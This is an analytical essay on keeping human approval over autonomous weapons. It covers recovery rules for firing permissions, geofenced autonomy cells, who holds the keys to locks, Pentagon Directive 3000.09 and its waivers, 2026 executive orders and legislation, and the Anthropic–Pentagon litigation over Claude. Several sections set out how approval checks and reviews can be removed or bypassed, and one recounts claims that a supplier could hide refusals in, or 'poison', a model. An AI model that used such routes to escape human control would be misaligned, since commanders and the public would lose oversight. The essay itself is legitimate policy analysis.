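Some approvals to fire cover more than one shot or last longer than half a minute. For example, a commander might let a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, attack certain vehicles in a defined area. In a second 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli asks what should happen when the conditions behind such an approval stop being met and are later met again.

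His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." When the link drops, navigation becomes unreliable, or smoke obscures the target, the weapon should lose the affected permission at once. It should regain the permission only after the data has stayed good for a while, an independent sensor agrees, or an operator approves again. One clean image after thirty seconds of corrupted ones shouldn't be enough by itself.

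The rules for losing and regaining permission differ because an enemy can manipulate the recovery. Suppose a jammer runs for nine seconds and pauses for one. A drone that regains permission after any good reading could be ready to attack 60 times in ten minutes, each time relying on one second of data that the enemy chose to let through. If it needs 30 seconds of uninterrupted good data, it never regains permission during this jamming. But the drone must also wait 30 seconds when the jamming really has ended. At 100 km/h, it covers about 830 metres in that time and may pass its target. Oktenli accepts that the right delay will vary, and would set different recovery rules for a short-range defence against a mass attack and a munition flying near civilians.

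Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission lapses if the target track, position estimate or software version changes before the weapon fires. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates parts of this in software agents, including the rejection of approvals issued before a relevant change. Oktenli reports no trials on weapons. He proposes that testers plot a weapon's permissions while jamming it, to see whether it regains them too soon.

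The rule alone doesn't keep a human in the loop. If better sensor data is enough to restore permission, the weapon can resume attacking without anyone approving a particular target. The rule restores human approval only if it requires new input from an operator, which needs a working link.

Authority that recovers slowly also needs an upper limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), another paper on software agents, accepts that authority may rise and fall but argues that good performance should not raise the maximum. Applied to weapons, this would rule out letting a gun fire without approval on the grounds that gunners nearly always accept its proposals. Commanders could still raise the maximum, but only through a separate decision.

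### Limits loaded before launch

In a Lieber Institute essay, Michael Carey proposes dividing the battlefield into cells as an alternative to approving each shot. A commander would rate the risk in each cell, set the most autonomy a drone may use there and attach a start and end time. A cell with no civilians or friendly troops might permit attacks on a defined class of target. In a cell with a hospital, a drone with a lower safety rating would need direct human control.

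The drone carries this map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour when it crosses a boundary or a time limit expires, without a radio command. When the time expires, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new plan. Expiry is the only form of recall that still works without a radio link. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives a fictional example in which headquarters can cancel a search-and-rescue drone's mission, but the drone receives the cancellation only after contact returns. Until then, the mission plan determines where the drone's authority ends.

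The drone must determine its own position, which is harder when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Inertial navigation estimates position from the drone's own motion, but its error grows over time. If the error grew by one metre every second, it would reach 300 metres after five minutes. In a square cell two kilometres across, the drone would then have to keep 300 metres from every edge to be sure of staying in it, which leaves about half the area. After 17 minutes there would be no safe area left. Carey recognises this and would bar a drone from acting alone in any cell where its position is too uncertain.

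Carey's map is a good lock on place and time, but it replaces human approval of each engagement instead of protecting it. The scheme makes responsibility easier to trace because every boundary would record who set it, when they set it and when it expires. Investigators could then ask whether that person had classified the cell correctly. As written, however, the scheme would let one officer enlarge a cell or extend its hours within minutes, without a second signature.

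### Would strict locks give the enemy a sanctuary?

If a weapon can't fire without a link, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. This is the most serious objection to any strict lock, and Lemnitzer made nearly the same one to PALs.

Oktenli replies that jamming should remove only the permissions that depended on the lost information. A drone that loses permission to attack could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return home. He also points out that leaving the weapon's full permissions in place doesn't defeat the jammer, since the drone would attack on bad data. This is a good answer to the claim that strict locks make a weapon useless, but it doesn't fully answer the sanctuary objection, because a soldier protected by a jammer is still safe from a drone that isn't allowed to attack.

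Other weapons can still attack that soldier, including fibre-optic drones and artillery aimed at a position that a drone has reported. A jammer that runs continuously also reveals its position, which may be why Oktenli describes brief interference as harder to locate. The protection is real but incomplete, and it has military drawbacks. These are smallest for fixed defences, where an operator can control the gun through a cable that a jammer can't interrupt. For a cheap drone sent beyond radio range, a strict lock may mean giving up many attacks, and an army short of pilots will face that loss every day.

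Nuclear planners never found a lock that avoided this choice. The Americans kept the option of releasing codes to the field, and the British did not use codes. Under the 1996 American manual, the requirement for positive control stays the same in war, but nuclear commanders can meet it more easily than drone units can because they expect to send very few launch orders and can build several protected ways to send them. A brigade may have to approve hundreds of drone attacks in a week over links that cost less than the drone.

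### Who holds the key?

The locks differ most in how someone would remove them and whether anyone else would find out.

| Lock | Who holds the key | What removal takes | What happens on failure | Would outsiders notice removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL with the code kept at headquarters | Higher command | Releasing the code, or expert work inside the weapon | The weapon stays locked | Probably not, if headquarters releases the code |
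| Minuteman before 1977, by Blair's account | The launch crew | Nothing | The crew can still unlock the missile | No |
| British Trident procedure | Several crew members together | Persuading or deceiving many people | The captain may open the letter | The crew would, but perhaps nobody ashore |
| Capability left out | Nobody | New parts, software and testing | The machine can't attack alone | Yes, if they can inspect it |
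| Computer not connected to the trigger | The person who fires | Rewiring | No shot | Yes, if they can open it |
| Signed software | Whoever signs updates | One signed update | The machine doesn't start | Only by checking the software version |
| Two signed approvals | Any two of three holders | Sharing keys, or a signed update | No shot once the approval expires | Hardly ever, if holders share keys |
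| Area and time limits | The commander who loads them | Loading a bigger area or longer period | The most restrictive mode | Only if they can see the mission records |

In every row with a key, the lock restrains people who don't have the key. American officials recognised this early. A State Department paper summarised by President and the Bomb, an archive of documents on nuclear authority, warned that a mechanical interlock wouldn't prevent use by anyone with the "key". PALs protect against thieves, allies and junior officers, but not against the president. Similarly, an army that requires signed approvals for its own robots protects itself against its gunners and enemy hackers, but it can still order its engineers to sign an update that removes the requirement.

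A lock can restrain a weapon's owner only if someone else holds the key. This is conceivable for police robots, even for individual uses of force, because sieges are rare and often last for hours. A city could require one signature from an official outside the police department. Armies are very unlikely to accept a lock that needs an outsider's key for each shot, for the reason Lemnitzer gave, which is that they couldn't fire if they lost contact with the key holder.

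An outside key would be easier for an army to accept on software updates than on firing, because it needs to fire within seconds but can usually wait days to change what its guns can do without approval. Manufacturers may already hold that key, because they often write and sign the software. Whether they could use it to refuse a change depends on the contract and on what the government can compel them to do.

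## Which laws and official reviews keep the requirement in force?

An army that holds the signing key for its own weapons can order an update that removes the approval check. Whether it does depends on which officials have to agree and who finds out. Directive 3000.09 determines most of this for American weapons, but it protects human approval only indirectly.

### Two rounds of permission

The directive asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Instead, a service that wants one has to get permission twice. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's full text, sets out roughly this sequence:

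1. The service works out whether the weapon is exempt from senior review, and documents its reasons.
2. If it isn't exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
3. The service builds and tests the weapon.
4. Three officials must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the other two stay the same.

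In the first round, the officials mostly check plans, such as how the service will test the weapon and whether the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. By the second round, the service must have shown that operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. Lawyers review the weapon in both rounds.

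One condition comes close to an approval requirement. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get "additional operator input". A person therefore has to set these limits, but nobody has to approve each target within them.

The definitions of formal development and fielding leave some work outside the approval requirement. Formal development starts only after an early design review, so engineers can build a prototype before seeking approval. Fielding means operational use and excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". The armed robotic vehicle that six companies assembled at Fort Carson in under 48 hours probably needed no senior approval, which seems fine on a test range. A commander who took such a prototype to war and called it an experiment would have a weaker case for skipping approval, because the definition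 counts prototypes in operational use as fielded.

Breaking Defense reported that experts saw the 2023 revision as helpful to weapon developers. The revision added a flow chart and a working group to guide developers through the process, and it set no major new limits.

### Who is excused from the review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
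- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and target only materiel
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on materiel, such as jammers

The third exemption, added in 2023, is a small case of function creep in the rule itself. The original argument for letting a gun fire by itself was that people would die if it waited for human authorization. The new exemption lets a gun fire by itself to protect a robot, and it doesn't mention sudden or mass attacks.

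The service that wants the weapon is also the first to decide whether an exemption applies. The working group can advise, but only when a service asks. An honest mistake or a generous reading of "local defense" could therefore mean that the senior officials never review the weapon.

The 2023 revision also dropped a rule from the 2012 version about lost communications links, which Ukrainian drone pilots deal with every day. The rule required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not attack targets that no operator had selected if it lost its link. Dropping it may matter little, because a weapon that picks new targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode and should need senior review anyway. But an engineer could follow the old rule without first deciding what counts as a mode.

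### The waiver

In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. This lets two people set aside a process that normally requires four officials and two rounds of approval. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it. Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

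A waiver lifts only the senior review. The military service must still test the weapon, train its operators and obey the law of war. But in the senior review, officials from outside the service check that it has done these things, so these duties are easier to neglect without that review.

There is a good case for some kind of waiver, because an army whose bases are under attack from a new type of drone can't wait for two rounds of approval. But there would be little downside to making each waiver expire after, say, six months unless the deputy secretary renewed it.

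### Does a software update start a new review?

On paper, adding autonomy through software triggers the review, because the directive covers autonomous weapons that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system". A service that gave a remotely fired gun a mode for choosing its own targets would therefore need both approvals, unless an exemption applied. Commanders in the field need the same approval before they modify or use a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

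The rule is less clear for updates to an approved weapon. They need a new review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. If officials approved a loitering munition for attacks on tanks, retraining its software to recognise the same tanks in snow probably wouldn't count as a substantial difference, but adding pickup trucks to its targets probably would. A service could also add armoured cars, then army lorries, then pickup trucks, in steps that each look minor.

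Switching between modes that the officials have already approved does not trigger a new review. For example, if they approved a turret with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode, a gunner can switch between them as long as the use stays within that approval. The review controls whether a weapon has an autonomous mode, but has much less effect on how often anyone uses it.

The testing rules are better at catching a small code change with a large effect. They rely partly on a state transition matrix, a table showing which operating states a weapon can move to from each state. A simplified turret might have four states: searching, tracking, approved and firing. With a human in the loop, the turret can go from tracking to approved when a gunner presses a button, and then from approved to firing, but it can't go straight from tracking to firing. An update that makes the turret autonomous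 adds that direct route, and a tester who compares the old table with the new one will see it even if the programmer changed only a single line.

Under the directive, a change to this table "may require" new operational tests of the whole weapon. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, decides whether they are needed, so the safeguard depends on that office having enough staff to review each change.

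### Orders to go faster

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon seems to have missed the order's early-September deadline for updating the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in late July for modest changes to the definitions.

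The order also requires a review of the directive every year, and these reviews could matter more than any single revision. The 2012 directive lasted just over ten years before officials replaced it. Anyone who wants to loosen or tighten its successor will now have a scheduled chance each year.

The order does not require the Pentagon to remove human approval. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy that, and perhaps so would an officer who reviewed the results and corrected the software the next day. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss an order that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Under such an order, the people who decide whether approval is slowing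 them down also enforce the approval requirement.

A week after the order, Senator Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, worried that a revision might compress testing or make it harder for operators to exercise judgment. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that adversaries would provoke or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn host countries against American bases (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). These military reasons for caution may persuade commanders more than a general appeal to human dignity would.

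The Pentagon's software procedures, in force since 8 September, promote speed but contain a useful check. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that they encourage programmers to use AI and treat the code it writes as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. The software that makes a gun wait for approval should surely count as safety-critical, so a coding tool couldn't lawfully remove it without a person agreeing. Teams must also record which AI models they used. But the rule only governs changes to the code and doesn't determine who may fire. A programmer with hundreds of AI-written changes to approve also faces the same temptation as an officer with hundreds of targets to approve them without checking each one properly.

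Other measures speed up purchases. Exempt weapons skip the senior review but still go through the ordinary process for buying and fielding equipment. In November Hegseth issued guidance to reform that process for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the process as historically lengthy. A gun like the Bullfrog could therefore avoid the senior review and pass quickly through the ordinary process.

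Hegseth has also been reorganising the offices that handle drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July he ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of such weapons. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The new command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

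None of this changes who approves a shot. It does mean that slow progress in Congress may not slow the Pentagon much.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could make the directive harder to change by turning it into law, and a Senate committee has tried. The vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Pentagon policy each year. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the existing review process into statute and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in practice. Weapons would need to:

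- let operators supervise them, and intervene in an attack or end it
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of this language came from Democratic senators' bills, but the Republican majority included it in the main text. The committee was not hostile to autonomy, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

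O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the amendment would effectively override the president's order by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". This is right only if supervision counts as being in the chain, because a Phalanx in automatic mode with a sailor ready to stop it would comply, even though nobody would have to approve each engagement.

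The Senate draft would still be stricter than the directive on drones that hunt without any link to an operator, like those in the reported "Terminator mode" test. An operator could hardly supervise such a drone or step in. Senior officials could approve one under the directive but probably not under the Senate draft, unless lawyers accepted a timer or a boundary loaded before launch as a way of ending the attack.

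After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, the draft's record-keeping would also let investigators look up what an autonomous weapon had relied on. It would not help with Minab itself if it covers weapons but not the targeting software that people use to choose where to send them.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) would have to check that the weapons work as expected against a real adversary. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two thirds, and Hegseth had already cut its staff by about half in 2025. Unless Congress restores the money, the testing duty could remain law while hardly anyone checks compliance, and no legislator would have to vote against requiring human judgment.

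Congress has had difficulty passing the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version by 216–212 on 22 July. A week earlier, the Senate had voted 50–46 to open debate on its own version, ten short of the 60 votes needed. According to the Arms Control Association, the House text would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues as the Senate's, but it is less specific and defers more to the department. Negotiators could therefore drop most of the Senate's requirements and still present the result as a compromise.

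The bill had probably not become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House text but no final agreement. In the 30 November memo, legislation for the new command was also treated as something that might not pass, although the Senate draft would create a similar command. Both are weak evidence. Enactment in December would not be unusual, since these acts have become law on average 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November.

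### Why nuclear launch is the exception

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review then used the phrase in a commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

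This promise to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons was comparatively easy to make. The president alone already decides on nuclear use, so requiring a human adds no work or delay. Warning of an attack might come only minutes ahead, but American submarines at sea would survive it, so the country could retaliate without rushing to launch. A mistaken nuclear launch would also do far more harm than a mistaken strike with a conventional weapon. In 1983, software set to launch on a warning would have fired when a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, but the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

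Strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin disagreed in a 2019 essay for War on the Rocks, arguing that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time and that the United States might need an automated response. Generals make the same argument about speed when discussing drones, but so far governments have rejected it for nuclear weapons.

In October 2024, guidance issued with NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum on national security AI, forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from those same nuclear decisions. On 16 November, Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress added a statement of policy to its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

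These versions differ in strength and scope. The 2022 policy is the broadest, because "informing" a decision includes the warning that reaches the president. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. It isn't a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's launch systems to verify it. The 2024 act is a statute, but its statement of policy uses "should", which is weaker than a prohibition. The Senate's 2026 draft would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not stop AI from assessing a warning or choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to forbid AI targeting, but the committee left it out.

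Trump's June order rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which seems to include the October 2024 prohibition on removing humans from nuclear decisions. If so, the explicit rule lasted less than 20 months in that form. The published order doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex might. Any repeal was probably a side effect of clearing away a predecessor's policy, not a decision to automate launches.

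### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to formulate elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be a treaty. They scheduled a review conference for 16–20 November 2026 to consider the result. The group's working drafts called for human judgement and control suited to the context, which is closer to what the American directive requires than to a rule that a person must approve each shot.

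The group in Geneva works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against the resolution and can still block an agreement in Geneva.

No agreement at the November conference could have bound any army by December, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 countries have consented to it, and then only for countries that have joined. Even the convention's successful ban on blinding laser weapons, adopted in 1995, took almost three years to enter into force. Countries agreed to that ban before armies had come to depend on such lasers, whereas armies in Ukraine already depend on autonomous drones.

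### Who can undo each rule?

The table runs roughly from the easiest rule to undo to the hardest. The speeds are estimates, except for the treaty's notice period.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement | Either leader | At once | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Rules of engagement | A senior commander | Hours or days | Can require approval of each shot |
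| Senior review of one weapon | The deputy secretary, at one official's request | Days | Permission before development and fielding |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | One signature | Ability to monitor and correct AI |
| Directive 3000.09 | The department's leaders | Weeks or months | "Appropriate" judgment |
| Treaty protocol, if there were one | For the United States, in practice the president | A year's notice, and longer in wartime | Nothing yet |
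| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber | Usually months | In the Senate draft, supervision and a way to intervene |

The strictest rules are usually the easiest to drop. Rules of engagement can require a gunner to ask permission before every shot, but a commander can change them before the next patrol. The directive is harder to change, partly because it is vague enough for everyone at the Pentagon to accept.

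In the United States, a statute may be harder to undo than a treaty, although treaties are usually the most durable kind of rule. Presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress, as Trump did in 2020 with the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights. Repealing a statute takes the votes of hundreds of legislators. The Senate's 60-vote threshold, which blocked debate on the defence bill in July, would also protect the bill's provisions from repeal once they became law.

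A country that leaves the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must give a year's notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. No statute has this protection, and Congress can act very quickly in an emergency. Both chambers authorized war against those responsible for the September 11 attacks within three days of the attacks. Congress might repeal a statute on human approval in the first week of a war, when it would matter most, even if the statute had survived years of peacetime lobbying.

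### The case against writing it into law

A statute that required a person to approve every shot would outlaw the automatic mode of the Phalanx, which the US Navy has relied on for decades. Sailors could die if a missile arrived before an officer could approve the shot. Legislators could exempt defence against missiles, as the directive does, but they would have to define it and decide whether it includes shooting at a drone, a drone with a pilot nearby, or the pilot. Each time engineers built something legislators hadn't foreseen, the law would either forbid a sensible weapon or allow a bad one until Congress acted. Experts still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, so the definition would probably be wrong from the start.

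Opponents of strict laws also argue that adversaries won't follow them. This argument has some merit for weapons that fight other machines, where the slower side loses, but less when the target is a person on foot. If an American soldier takes ten seconds to approve a shot at a suspected fighter, the delay rarely loses the war. Russia was willing to let a drone choose what to hit at a petrol station, but this doesn't show that it gained anything by doing so.

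A strict law might also shift work to agencies or weapons it didn't cover. A ban that applied only to the Defense Department would leave out the CIA, and a ban on "autonomous" weapons would give programme managers a reason to describe their weapons as semi-autonomous.

These objections are good arguments against writing the human authorization requirement into statute, but much weaker arguments against writing in a procedure for changing it. California's AB 481 mostly works this way, since it bans very little and makes police get a public vote before they use equipment for a new purpose. Congress could similarly leave the definitions to the directive but require the defense secretary to notify Congress before any weapon attacks people without human approval of each engagement. It could keep the waiver for urgent need, so that a commander facing a swarm could still act the same day, but make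 each waiver expire.

Much of that notice would be secret, so members of the armed services committees would learn of a change, but most of Congress and the public might not. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their vote within a week because protesters knew about it. People outside the committees couldn't protest a change disclosed only in a classified letter.

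## Can a supplier's refusal keep a human in control?

A company that supplies an army or a police force is outside its chain of command, so it can refuse to build, sell or update a product and can tell the public why, which officers and civil servants usually can't. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon excluded it from military work. Makers of police drones and robots have also set limits on arming their products, and some have since loosened those limits.

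### What still works after delivery

A supplier has four main ways to limit how customers use a product.

| Means | How it works | Does it work after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the product in certain ways | Yes, if the supplier finds out about a breach and can do something about it |
| Feature left out | The supplier never builds an autonomous mode, or trains an AI model to refuse certain requests | Yes, until someone adds the feature or replaces the product |
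| Refusal to modify | The supplier won't write new software or train a new version | Yes, and it matters more as the product ages |
| Withdrawal of service | The supplier cuts off access, repairs or spare parts | Yes, if the supplier hosts or maintains the product, but much less if the customer holds a working copy |

Anthropic had little control over Claude once the Pentagon had a copy. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what military users type into it. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a "purely contractual limit", and the company might never have known if an officer had broken it.

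Anthropic could still decline to supply the next version of Claude, since engineers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and have to train a replacement. Hardware makers can similarly withhold support. Boston Dynamics has said that arming its Spot robot voids the warranty and ends updates and repairs. An armed Spot would still work at first, but a police department would have trouble keeping it running for years.

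### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit appeals court says in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that autonomous warfare with Claude could involve the model classifying an object as a military target, determining that the conditions for attack are met and launching the strike.

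In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without a person deciding. His argument about weapons was based on current technology, so Anthropic might have dropped that limit for a more reliable model.

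Neither limit covered Claude's reported work in Maven, the targeting platform, because officers approved those strikes. Anthropic's terms therefore did nothing about hurried approvals.

The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
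- On 26 February Amodei refused publicly.
- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label. His department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.
- On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

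The two threats of 24 February are hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to keep and too important to lose. On 4 March, the day after the formal label, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The argument about operational reliance

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders need to know their software will work. In his memo justifying the label, Michael cited Anthropic's refusal of the new term, its ability to change its models, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. He wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's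 president, Nicolás Maduro.

Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If so, some military operations would have needed a company employee's approval. General Lemnitzer's objection to nuclear locks applies to that arrangement too. But a ban with no exceptions would have restricted the military more. In the order, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

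Anthropic answered that it had never objected to any particular military operation. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about. During the case, the government first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. It later conceded that access to deployed models was not its real concern and said the company might "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could hide something in an update.

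ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. It is reasonable to worry that such models could contain hidden refusals, but that worry applies to every supplier's models. It is also a reason to keep a person in the loop, because if the Pentagon can't test a model well enough to know when it will refuse an order, it will have trouble establishing that the model can safely choose whom to kill.

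### Two courts, two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Also "otherwise manipulate" a product |
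| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down this label, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld the label under the 2018 law |

The rulings differ mostly because the definitions are worded differently. Lin, applying the narrower one, held that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that definition, but that the 2018 law covers manipulation even without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as saying that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

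As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies can still use Claude, and military contractors can use it for unrelated business.

The rulings conflict over motive. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term must have caused its exclusion, because the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and suffered no retaliation until it refused (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage). Lin reasoned that the restrictions had also been in place for two years without trouble, and that the Pentagon acted against the company only after the argument became public. The refusal and the publicity came within the same few weeks, so the timing can't show which one caused the exclusion. Lin also had evidence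 from Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Lin's order describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit was more interested in future versions, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It quoted no evidence that Anthropic planned to sabotage a future version, but under its reading of the law, the restrictions the company had openly chosen were enough.

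The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect suppliers whose products are very different from Anthropic's. A supplier's refusal protects human control best when the supplier builds it into the product or can withhold an update, and the court treated those powers as a security risk. A turret maker that kept the signing key for its software and refused to add an autonomous mode might face the same label. The maker would have a better defence if the Pentagon had agreed to that design when it bought the turret.

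In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it required deception. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's opposing concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

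On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted, based on three major cases since 2018, that the court would grant it. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

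### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 contains no general requirement for human control, so the clause may forbid very little. It would forbid even less if the Pentagon loosened its policy.

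OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety software, which could give it more control after delivery than Anthropic had. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei called this software "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, and the weapons clause seems to deserve the criticism more than the software does. But if the software did block a military request, OpenAI would be doing what the D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic.

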